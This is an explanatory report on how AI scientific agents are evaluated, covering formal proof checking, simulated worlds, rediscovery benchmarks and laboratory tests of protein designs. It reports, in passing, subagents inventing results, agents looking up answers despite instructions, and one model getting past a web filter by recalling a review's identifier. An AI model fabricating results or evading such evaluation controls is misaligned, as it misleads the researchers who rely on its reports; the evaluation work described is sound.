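# Evaluating whether AI scientific agents produce accurate, reproducible and novel results

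## Accuracy, reproducibility and novelty as things to measure

A scientific agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out research. It reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and writes up the outcome, choosing each next action itself. Some agents work only on a computer, in fields such as machine learning and mathematics, while others direct laboratory robots. Agents can now produce more finished papers and proofs than specialists have time to check. Evaluating them means finding out whether their results are true, whether other people can reproduce them, and whether they are new.

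In a well-known early case, The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, produced a short paper on training neural networks. The system proposed adding a penalty during training to encourage representations built from reusable parts, so that the network would cope better with new combinations of familiar pieces. It wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported a negative result. Reviewers at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, scored the paper high enough for acceptance. But the system's makers checked the code and found signs that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, as they report in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

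A reported finding is accurate if it is true, reproducible if another person running the same code on the same data would get the same numbers, and novel if nobody had already published the idea. The overlap between training and test examples matters a lot for accuracy, because testing a network on examples it was trained on reveals little about how it handles new combinations, whichever way the result comes out. It does not affect reproducibility, since code with that flaw can return identical numbers every time. Neither the overlap nor a successful rerun shows whether the penalty was a new idea.

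Good prose doesn't show that a result is accurate, reproducible or novel either. King (2026) writes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that "fluent scientific prose is not discovery." *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026), an analysis of how AI research and peer review adapt to each other, collects some of the evidence. In a 2025 trial by Beel and colleagues, five of twelve agent-run experiments failed to execute, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. When other researchers changed only the rhetoric of papers, AI review scores changed. Helpfulness ratings have the same weakness, because they record a reader's impression of a text, and a wrong number doesn't change how the text reads.

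### What the words mean

Evaluators start by breaking an agent's output into claims, which are single checkable statements such as a reported number or a conclusion. Accuracy is the share of claims that are true or properly supported by evidence. This share can be misleading because it counts every claim equally. A paper with forty correct claims about its set-up and one false claim in its title would score about 98%, even though its main claim is false.

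The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) explains accuracy with arrows on an archery target. Three arrows close together in the outer ring are precise but inaccurate. If nobody knows where the bull's-eye is, the tight cluster is no evidence of accuracy, because the same bias may have shifted all three arrows. Likewise, ten agent runs that agree may all contain the same bug. In original research nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so much of the work of evaluation is finding a substitute for it.

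To define reproducibility and replicability, the Academies' committee began by asking whether researchers present their data and analysis clearly enough for someone to check them, whether a check confirms the result, whether the result appears again when someone redoes the study with new data, and whether it holds in a wider range of settings. The committee used the need for new data to separate the two terms. Reproduction means obtaining the same result from the same data and code. With agents, the term also covers code that someone has rebuilt from the written description. Replication means obtaining a consistent result from new data or a new experiment. It comes in degrees, because two careful measurements of a noisy system rarely match exactly.

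Usage is inconsistent, as the committee acknowledged. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, defined the two terms the opposite way in 2016. In AI research, "replication" often means rewriting a published paper's code from scratch, as in PaperBench, one of the tests that Abram (2026) surveys in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*. This is reproduction in the sense used here, because it reruns a known study.

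Another quantity to measure for agents is run-to-run variation, or how much the result changes when the same agent gets the same task again. An agent may write perfectly reproducible code in one run, then choose a different method and reach a different conclusion in the next, even with identical instructions. Rerunning the code from the first run would not reveal this variation.

An idea or result is novel if it does not appear in earlier work. As King points out, an evaluator's unfamiliarity with an idea is weak evidence that it is new, so the search has to cover papers, preprints, patents, databases and any other sources the model could draw on. King accepts that a combination of known facts can be novel, provided it changes what people can predict, explain or do. That condition partly concerns significance, or how much a result matters. Significance is separate from novelty, since a sum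 that nobody has worked out before is new but of no interest.

### How the properties come apart

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an experiment in which agents chose their own questions and a reviewer reran every draft, includes a clear example of a reproducible error. In run 018, the regenerated paper matched the submitted one byte for byte. Its numbers were correct, but they did not support the agent's claim that a set of embeddings (numerical representations of data) improved its predictions. The planned controls, which shuffled the embeddings or changed the random seed, shifted the results by as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying such a claim but did not apply it in the abstract. It withdrew the claim after review.

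An accurate result may not be novel. Thomas Bloom's website catalogues hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of them, Problem 397, with a proof that another AI system formalised for the proof checker Lean. The proof was sound, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that the problem had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

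The AI Scientist's workshop paper is an example of the opposite case, in which an idea passed the system's own literature search but did not work when tried. Reporting the failure was right, because an evaluator who scores only the originality of proposals would miss it.

The Erdős problems also show the properties separating at scale. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, on 700 problems that the website listed as open. The agent's built-in checker passed 212 answers, and mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200:

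| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct, and answering the question Erdős meant | 13 | 6.5% |
| Also apparently new | 5 | 2.5% |
| Also worth a research paper by itself | 0 | 0% |

Any of these rows could have been reported as the headline success rate. The most surprising drop is from 63 to 13. The other fifty answers were valid proofs of a misread or badly worded problem, so a claim can be true without answering the question that was asked. Of the 13, eight already had solutions in print. The other five seemed new, down from nine before further searching, and Feng and colleagues treat their classification as an upper bound on novelty. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) supports their caution. It reports that a public wiki of AI work on these problems now lists at least 24 solutions whose precedents were found afterwards, and at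 least 57 for which nobody has found one.

Aletheia's run dates from December 2025, and its modest results don't show what AI can do in mathematics now. Later in 2026, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample, in three or more dimensions, to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous open problem in algebra. Judged only by whether it had been published before, the counterexample is as new as Aletheia's five solutions, but it is far more significant.

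### The parts of an evaluation

Anyone designing an evaluation has to set a task, decide what the agent may use and what it must submit, find something to compare the submission with, choose a grader, and turn the grades into a result. Each choice affects which of the three properties, accuracy, reproducibility and novelty, the evaluation can detect.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *ResearchClawBench* (2026) has a typical design. Its 40 tasks span ten scientific fields, and each is based on a published paper. The agent receives related literature and the raw data, but not the paper itself. A score of 50 means the agent matched the paper's findings, and a higher score means it went beyond them. The best autonomous agent in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code, averaged 21.5.

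An agent's harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, largely determines what the agent may use. The agent is the model and harness together, so its score reflects both. ResearchClawBench therefore tested seven complete agents and, separately, seventeen models inside one plain harness. In *AstaBench*, Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier comparisons for ignoring differences in cost and tool access. If one agent has a better search engine and ten times the budget, those advantages may explain its higher score, rather than the model. To address this, they ran 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems in a shared research environment with standard search tools.

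Access also creates a risk of contamination, where the agent can find the answer in its training data, on the web or in leftover files. Abram stresses that a training cutoff is a weak defence, because an agent can search the live web and a paper's content leaks into lecture slides, forum posts and transcripts of talks. Using only very recent papers helps, but monthly changes in scores may then come from differences in the papers rather than the agents.

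The submission may be a single number, a proof, or a paper with code and logs. A finished paper alone leaves out much of how the work was done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (2026), a pair of case studies, the lead agent delegated work to subagents, which invented or misrepresented results five times. The lead agent had been told to double-check and caught all five before the final draft. A grader who saw only that draft could not have known how often the process went wrong, or how much depended on the instruction to double-check.

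Ideally, evaluators would compare an agent's result with an answer they already know. But as Abram describes, the agent may look up the answer to a solved problem, and nobody can say whether its answer to an unsolved one is right. Some problems avoid this dilemma because they are hard to solve but easy to verify, but most research questions are not like that. A common fallback is a rubric, a list of separately scored criteria such as whether the agent ran a suitable control or whether its conclusion follows from its table. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but its criteria may still be wrong.

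The grader can be a program, a human expert or an AI judge, meaning a language model with or without tools. Lu, Lu and colleagues built an AI judge for The AI Scientist's papers in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (2026). It writes five reviews, then weighs them in a sixth pass and decides whether to accept the paper. Judges can suffer from contamination too, so the team compared its verdicts with real conference decisions on papers from before and after the model's training cutoff. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 69% before the cutoff and 66% after, so memorised decisions can explain little of the judge's accuracy. King rejects language-model review as a final test and wants claims checked against nature or formal proof. A proof checker can certify that an argument is valid, but not that the formal statement captures the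 problem someone cared about or that the theorem isn't already in print.

### From Adam to coding agents

In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) in effect checked accuracy, novelty and significance separately, on a small scale. They presented Adam, a robot that studied yeast enzymes whose genes nobody had identified. Its software proposed candidate genes and chose experiments, its robotics grew yeast strains that lacked those genes, and its software then analysed the growth curves. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 12 with no earlier evidence were confirmed at the 5% level. The team searched the literature by hand and found strong existing evidence for six others, which was missing from the incomplete database Adam used. For one enzyme, they purified the proteins from three candidate genes and tested them directly, and all three behaved as Adam had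 predicted. They called the new knowledge "of a modest kind".

Adam could state only the hypotheses that its logical model of yeast allowed. Language models removed that restriction, so a team can no longer count on a short, orderly list of claims to check by hand. Sakana released The AI Scientist in 2024, and Lu and colleagues published their account of it in *Nature* in March 2026. The first version extended code templates that people had written. Its 2025 successor wrote its own starting code and explored many variants of an experiment in a branching search. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, October 2026) describes a third generation that uses general coding agents for every step and checks their work against rubrics it drafts itself. Claude Code, the top autonomous agent on ResearchClawBench, is also a general coding tool rather than one built specifically for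 science.

### One score or several

King, who led the work on Adam, argues that evaluators should report correctness, novelty, reproducibility and significance separately, along with autonomy, cost, safety and several other properties. A single score, he writes, "would conceal consequential trade-offs". His examples are a system that is highly autonomous and scientifically weak, and one that is scientifically capable and unsafe. He wants a profile of what a system can do, with its operating limits stated. Each property also calls for its own kind of evidence:

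| Property | What King asks | What he counts as strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is what the system claims true, or at least well backed by evidence? | A proof, or an experiment or observation made independently |
| Reproducibility (in his usage, close to replication) | Does the conclusion survive independent implementation? | Repetition at other sites and with other methods |
| Novelty | Was the core idea unknown before? | A thorough search of earlier work and a record made in advance |
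| Significance | How important is the result? | Independent experts and later scientific use |

A single combined score can hide which of the three qualities a result lacks. If a result gets one point each for being true, reproducible and new, and the points are averaged, the proof for Problem 397 scores two thirds. So does a false claim that is new and reproducible, though a reader can safely build only on the proof. Multiplying the points hides the same difference, because both results get zero. The reviewer in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* scored verifiability and novelty separately: all five drafts got a 5 for verifiability and only 2 or 3 for novelty. An average would have made the drafts look middling and hidden that they were easy to check but not very original.

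The argument against separate scores is practical. People have to choose between agents, and an agent searching through thousands of program variants needs one number to rank them by. Lange and colleagues found a workable compromise for their own system, which uses a single score to decide which program to keep as the best so far and a separate rubric to check whether the agent has carried out the experiment it promised. Passing one does not count towards the other. This works because a program can compute the score in their tasks. Nobody has a program that can compute the worth of a scientific paper, so King's position seems right there, even though separate scores take more work to produce. In the Aletheia study, the slowest step was finding out whether someone had already published the answers and whether the answers addressed the problems Erdős had meant. This took longer than running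 the agent or checking its proofs.

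## Tests with a known answer that is hidden from the agent

Grading Aletheia's answers took so much expert time partly because nobody had an answer key for the Erdős problems. Evaluators can avoid much of that work by choosing tasks whose answer they already know or a program can check. They can ask for a proof that a computer can check, put the agent in a simulated world whose laws they invented, or hide the conclusion of a published study and see whether the agent reaches it.

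### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Someone states the theorem in Lean, the agent supplies a proof, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The proof compiles only if every step passes, so accepting it doesn't require trusting the model (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a large batch of proofs from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes as an iconic question about how hard problems are to solve. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many variables and constraints. Each constraint links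 two variables, so that picking a value for one leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. Some of these puzzles have a solution that satisfies almost every constraint, while in others every assignment of values violates almost all of them. According to the conjecture, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

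The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, with citations that were often irrelevant and a central construction unlike anything she knew. A human referee might have given up on it, but Lean's check doesn't depend on the exposition, so a true result can pass however badly the paper explains it.

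The certificate covers only the formal statement, so it can be worthless if the definitions contain a mistake. If the Lean definition of these puzzles had allowed several values of one variable to share a partner, the formal statement would have followed from theorems from 1990s complexity theory, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it. There is no evidence that OpenAI's version has this flaw, but someone has to read the definitions to rule it out.

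Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project that teaches mathematicians to use Lean, gives a simple example of a misstatement. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake does little harm, since no proof of the false statement will compile, but mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are dangerous.

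Readers can also assume that a certificate proves more than its makers claimed. Xena counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release, about 45% with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

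Checking that a formal statement is correct can take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are right. Compiling a proof may also require a powerful computer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and Xena's reviewer had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

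Evaluators can guard against some of these failures by fixing the statement before the agent starts. *Formal Conjectures*, listed on Lean's package index, Reservoir, is a collection of open problems stated in Lean, with a warning that the statements may contain errors. The tool Comparator then checks that a submission proves the fixed statement and uses only permitted axioms, which stops an agent from assuming what it was supposed to prove. Lean's public leaderboard uses Comparator to verify entries. According to its Reservoir page, Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel, a sensible precaution because Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through.

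None of this certifies the proof in the accompanying paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They report that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The theorem still has a machine-checked proof, but a mathematician who wants to learn the method from the paper may be studying a different argument from the one the machine checked. Bastounis and colleagues also show that no program can faithfully translate every ambiguous mathematical text, though this doesn't prevent a careful person from checking a single paper.

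Lean also can't check whether a theorem is new. This mattered for Erdős Problem 397, but hardly for the Unique Games Conjecture, which every specialist knew was open.

### Simulated worlds with invented laws

Outside mathematics, an agent usually has to learn from experiments, and checking its conclusions against nature is slow. A simulator gives the evaluator a small artificial world whose laws are already known. An early example was DiscoveryWorld, released in 2024 by researchers led by the Allen Institute for AI. It had 120 tasks on eight topics, including rocket science and dating objects by radioactive decay. DiscoveryWorld scored whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it found the explanation, since an agent can finish a task by luck.

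ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, adopted this kind of test to address a common concern that language models can only rearrange rules they learned in training. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes five virtual worlds devoted to chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each has about five rules, all unlike those on Earth, so an agent's knowledge of real science is more likely to mislead it than help it. Rowstron and Chadha have kept the rules secret so that future models cannot learn them in training.

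The agent, called Albert, has the same structure whichever model runs it. It works through these steps:

1. An "Explorer" tries out the world's instruments, of which there are between three and six, and records some first observations.
2. A "Theorist" reads the records and proposes several hypotheses, each with an experiment to test it.
3. A "Director" picks the most useful hypothesis to test, or submits a final theory if it considers the problem solved.
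4. A "Technician" carries out the chosen experiment and has instructions not to change the plan.

Albert then returns to the second step and continues for up to 24 hours. When the records grow too long for the model to read, a "Chronicler" condenses them. This division of work often lets the researchers see whether a failure came from a poor hypothesis, a badly chosen experiment or careless execution.

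Each tested model makes three attempts at each of five worlds. Gemini and GPT models count how many of the true rules each submitted theory contains, and people have checked many of those counts. A tested model's score is the number of rules found in its best attempt at each world, added up across all five worlds and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Scores rose sharply over the six months before the latest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds included some rules that no model found. Finding all the rules of a world that contradicts textbook science is good evidence against the doubt that prompted the project, at least for worlds this small and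 fully observable.

The scoring is lenient for a test of discovery. A model gets full marks if it finds every rule in one of its three attempts, even if it fails completely in the other two, so the score doesn't reflect variation between runs. Wrong rules don't lower the score either. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model that submits three true rules and two invented ones may score the same as a model that submits only the three true ones. A scientist using the first model's theory couldn't tell which two rules to discard. Rowstron and Chadha hope to add penalties for false rules and to grade the quality of the evidence.

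When agents in early runs could see shared folders or logs from previous attempts, some tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, because a capable agent will look for useful evidence, including old logs. But it meant that attempts were no longer independent, and one model could benefit from another's discoveries. So they ran each attempt in its own sandbox, an isolated environment, and restricted what the agent could remember between attempts.

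A companion test, the Alloy Benchmark, replaces hidden rules with a hidden formula. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best possible material, and each experiment returns noisy measurements of four properties, such as hardness. The simulator grades the final recipe without the noise, so an agent that trusts one lucky reading loses points. The agent also loses points for each experiment after the first 15. Rowstron and Chadha ran 50 attempts for each set-up, enough to see the variation that the best-of-three score hides. They also compared the agents with an ordinary optimisation program written with a coding tool. Surprisingly, letting agents write code or carry lessons from one attempt to the next did not automatically help much. When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 made the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per attempt, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

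A simulator's simplicity limits what a pass can show. Albert's instruments are software functions that always respond as designed, and it never encounters a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated sensor. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that using AI models to help build the worlds may have produced puzzles that suit those models.

### Rediscovering published findings

Published studies supply realistic questions that already have answers. The evaluator gives an agent a study's question and data, withholds the conclusion, and compares the agent's conclusion with the published one. Because the wording differs, the usual method is to break both conclusions into individual claims and count the matches.

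Precision is the share of the agent's claims that match the reference answer. Recall is the share of the reference claims that the agent found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), an average that stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose a paper's finding consists of four claims, and an agent submits ten claims that include three of those four. Its precision is 3/10, its recall is 3/4, and its F1 is 0.43. If it had submitted the same three matches and only one other claim, its precision, recall and F1 would all be 0.75. An agent therefore can't raise its F1 by listing every conclusion it can think of. ARIA's count of rules found measures only recall, so wrong rules don't lower it.

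*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) draws its 30 main tasks from papers on the behaviour of language models, published at leading machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. The agent has to design the experiment itself, whereas in some other tests it rebuilds one from the paper's description. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text. The hidden answer is that accuracy is highest when the information comes at the beginning or end and lowest when it comes in the middle. A language model extracts and matches the claims, and it agreed well with people on the one-third of reference answers that the team checked by hand.

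The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 23.4. Most of the runs date from August 2025, so the average is a poor guide to what current agents can do. The results are more useful as evidence of how much an agent's score can vary between runs. On one task, Claude Code's three attempts averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect scores and a zero would produce, so a single run could have scored either 100 or 0.

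Some of the failures came from missing controls. One source study tested whether a patient's race changes a model's medical predictions. The original researchers removed every racial indicator from the clinical notes, then put back a single label and compared the predictions. All four agents skipped the removal step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues about race. Two of them scored zero on every attempt. A test of coding ability might not have detected this, because the programs may run without errors.

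*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tests agents on findings from studies of gene activity in single cells. Reviewers ran the original code to confirm each finding before it went into the test. This check removes findings that don't reproduce, but a wrong finding can still pass if the code reproduces it. The final set has 41 findings from 13 papers, selected from ten candidates in each of 22 papers. An AI judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and full marks require every fact in the reference answer and no contradictions. The agent Biomni, using Claude Sonnet 4, averaged about 2.6.

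### Recall, web search and training cutoffs

An agent that gives the right answer may have remembered it from training. If a paper was published before the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, the model may have memorized the finding and could "rediscover" it without doing any research. Simulators with secret laws avoid this problem, but anyone building a test from published papers has to account for it.

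Wang and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing scores on papers from before and after the cutoff, for tasks of similar difficulty. They found no consistent advantage for older papers. For the OpenHands agent running GPT-5, average F1 on medium tasks fell from 44.5 before the cutoff to 23.1 after it, as memorisation would produce, but on hard tasks it rose from 22.6 to 31.0. Each of these groups had only five to seven papers, so the comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Wang and colleagues add that an agent that knows the answer still has to write and run working code. But F1 depends only on the final conclusion, so an agent could run a weak experiment and report what it remembered.

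HeurekaBench had a similar problem. It removed questions that language models could answer from memory, but some agents still recalled well-known marker genes instead of running the analysis that would have identified the active biological pathways. Others used the published literature, rather than the data, to eliminate options in multiple-choice questions.

Agents may also find the answer on the web, as Abram warned. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* Their test, SciConBench, has more than 9,200 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are expert assessments of all the studies on a medical question. The agent has to search for evidence and write a conclusion, and its score depends on how well that conclusion agrees with the reviewers'. For the main comparison, the team used 268 reviews published after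 the latest training cutoff of any of the original models.

Each agent worked with open web access and then with a filter between it and the web. The filter removes search results from Cochrane's own sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, and anything published after the review. It also blocks any web page that contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. Some models also answered with no tools at all:

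| System | F1 with no tools | F1 with open web | F1 with answer pages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Open web access raised Claude's score by 0.091, and blocking took nearly all of that away. o3-deep-research, an OpenAI system designed for long web searches, lost a third of its score. Agents had looked up the reviewers' conclusions even when told not to, so an instruction is not enough protection. (Wang and colleagues, who relied on instructions, found no such lookups when they inspected their agents' logs.)

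A filter this broad may also remove legitimate evidence, which could account for part of the drop. Jung and colleagues checked 150 tool outputs by hand and found that, on average, about 93% of what the filter removed should have been removed. The filter also caught about 97% of the material that could reveal the answer. It blocked every copy of the target reviews in the sample, and the material it missed was mostly indirect, such as news coverage. During testing, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro bypassed the filter by recalling a review's identification number and using it to fetch the article from a medical database. The team closed that gap but expects agents to find others.

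Newer models do better under the same restrictions. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter on, still far below the 0.95 that the reviewers' own conclusions receive from the scoring program. Models with later training cutoffs may have memorised the answers in a fixed set of reviews, so the project adds new reviews every month, according to its public results page, Princeton's *SciConBench* (2026). The project also tests three unchanging models on each new batch, and every model on a fixed core set. If the unchanging models score lower on a new batch, its reviews are probably harder.

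### When the agent disagrees with the published answer

Published findings are sometimes wrong, so an agent that contradicts one may be right, but a rediscovery test would still mark it down. If evaluators used such a test to choose or train agents, they could favour agents that repeat the accepted view.

Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by sorting their agents' unmatched claims into four types. Depending on the agent, 76% to 95% of these claims either contradicted the paper or were irrelevant to the question. Others drew conclusions that went further than the evidence supported. Only 4.5% to 10.9% were "alternative" claims, which were plausible and relevant but not supported by the original results. They conclude that clear errors greatly outnumber valid insights.

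That is reassuring about agents that find something extra, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. The sorting assumes the paper is correct, so an agent that correctly overturned a published result would be placed in the "contradictory" group, which held 42% to 71% of the unmatched claims. For agents of that generation, most contradictions probably were mistakes, and the team's study of where errors began gives some independent evidence of this. In the race study, for instance, the agents contradicted the paper after leaving out a control that the question plainly needed. Assuming the paper is correct becomes less safe as agents improve, because better agents make fewer mistakes and are more likely to notice errors in published work.

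The scoring rules can reduce the damage. HeurekaBench doesn't penalise additional findings that are compatible with the reference answer, but this lets an agent pad its report with untested claims. In SciConBench, a true statement that the review doesn't support lowers precision, and a contradiction lowers it further. The date filter makes this penalty fairer because it removes later studies, leaving the agent little access to new evidence that might justify a different conclusion. Most Cochrane reviews also keep the same conclusions when they are updated, according to earlier research that Jung and colleagues cite.

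The other two designs leave more room for originality. Lean accepts any valid proof, including one built on a construction that Moshkovitz called "alien craziness". In a simulator, the answer key can't be wrong about the laws because the evaluator wrote them. When an agent's result disagrees with a published finding, someone could rerun the original experiment and the agent's version side by side to see which was right, but the test would then lose the quick automatic score that makes rediscovery tests attractive.

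## Predictions tested by new laboratory experiments

All the tests described so far rely on an answer that is already known or that a program can check. When neither is available, a new experiment can supply the answer. The agent first commits to a prediction, for example that a certain drug will slow the growth of certain cancer cells, and then someone takes the measurement. Evaluators call this prospective testing. The agent can't have memorised or looked up the result because it doesn't exist yet, and a prediction that contradicts the literature still gets credit if the experiment confirms it.

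### CASP's rules for a blind test

The best-known model for such a test is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which the computational biologist John Moult and colleagues started in 1994 and have run every two years since. CASP tests how well research teams can predict the shape a protein folds into from its sequence of amino acids.

1. Laboratories that are about to determine a protein's structure, or have determined it but not released it, give the organisers the sequence.
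2. Teams submit predicted structures before a deadline. They may send up to five for each protein, but must mark one as their first choice.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structure, without knowing which team made which prediction.

The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within one, two, four and eight ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions when the assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92. The result persuaded biologists partly because rival teams had attempted the same proteins under the same rules and done much worse.

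The deadline prevents teams from using the results to make their predictions, and marking a first choice prevents them from taking credit for a fifth guess that happens to be right. None of the laboratory campaigns described below followed all of CASP's rules.

### Why a hit rate needs a baseline

Laboratory campaigns usually report a hit rate, the share of tested candidates that worked. Suppose a library holds 1,000 compounds, an agent picks 20 of them for testing, and six work. Whether 30% is impressive depends on what other ways of choosing would have achieved:

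| Who picks the 20 compounds | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, if 100 of the 1,000 work | 2 expected | 10% |
| Experts with the same information | 5 | 25% |
| The agent | 6 | 30% |

The agent's hit rate was three times the rate expected by chance. Random picking would produce six or more hits only about 1% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation. The evidence that the agent is better than the experts is much weaker. If the experts' long-run hit rate is 25%, an equally good agent would still get six or more hits in 38% of such trials. If 300 of the 1,000 compounds worked, the agent's 30% hit rate would be no better than chance.

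The most important baseline depends on the field. A random small protein almost never binds to a chosen target, so any protein designer beats chance, and the useful comparison is with experts or existing software. Many compounds harm cells at a high enough dose, so randomly chosen compounds may have a hit rate well above zero in a test of cancer drugs.

### Protein designs from OpenAI and Anthropic

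OpenAI published its preprint *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology* on November 24, 2026, along with a summary, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and general-purpose code to design minibinders, small proteins meant to bind a chosen spot on a target protein. Specialised biology models then supplied amino-acid sequences and helped select which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the proteins and found evidence that 35 (10.9%) bound their targets (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*).

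The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this hit rate with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program for designing proteins. The comparison is useful but rough, because the two campaigns had different targets, and the mix of targets can change an overall hit rate substantially even if the design method stays the same. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 hits were for one target, IL-17A, and eight were for another, VEGF-A. RFdiffusion's original test included neither of these, but it did include the other three, PD-L1, IL-7Rα and TrkA, for which OpenAI had five, three and one hits. If OpenAI divided its 322 designs about equally among the five targets, its hit rate on those three was only about 5%.

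OpenAI's other laboratory results have much higher rates because the tasks started from proteins that already worked. When GPT-6.2 redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 of 182 new sequences (70%) bound. When it redesigned segments of five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 (66%) still bound the target. So these rates aren't comparable with the 10.9%. A suitable baseline would be the share of antibodies that still bind after someone changes the same positions at random or with existing software.

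Anthropic had reported a similar campaign in August. Its models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed binders, and Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, tested them. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) were hits, with at least one hit for 14 of the 15 targets. It gives the field's usual rate as 10 to 15%. Claude operated an existing set of scientific tools, whereas GPT-6.2 generated the shapes itself, so these figures don't show which company's model is better. The campaign included some comparisons with humans. Adaptyv judged that Claude matched or exceeded human experts on many tasks, and one design beat the winning entry in a competition. But none of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Adaptyv and Anthropic released the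 sequences and measurements, so other laboratories can repeat the tests.

A hit in any of these campaigns shows only that two proteins bind. Further experiments are needed to show whether a binder binds only its target, survives in the body or has any useful effect.

### Drug candidates from the AI co-scientist and Robin

Google's AI co-scientist is a group of agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model that propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. A scientist sets the goal, and people carry out the experiments. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes three laboratory tests of its hypotheses.

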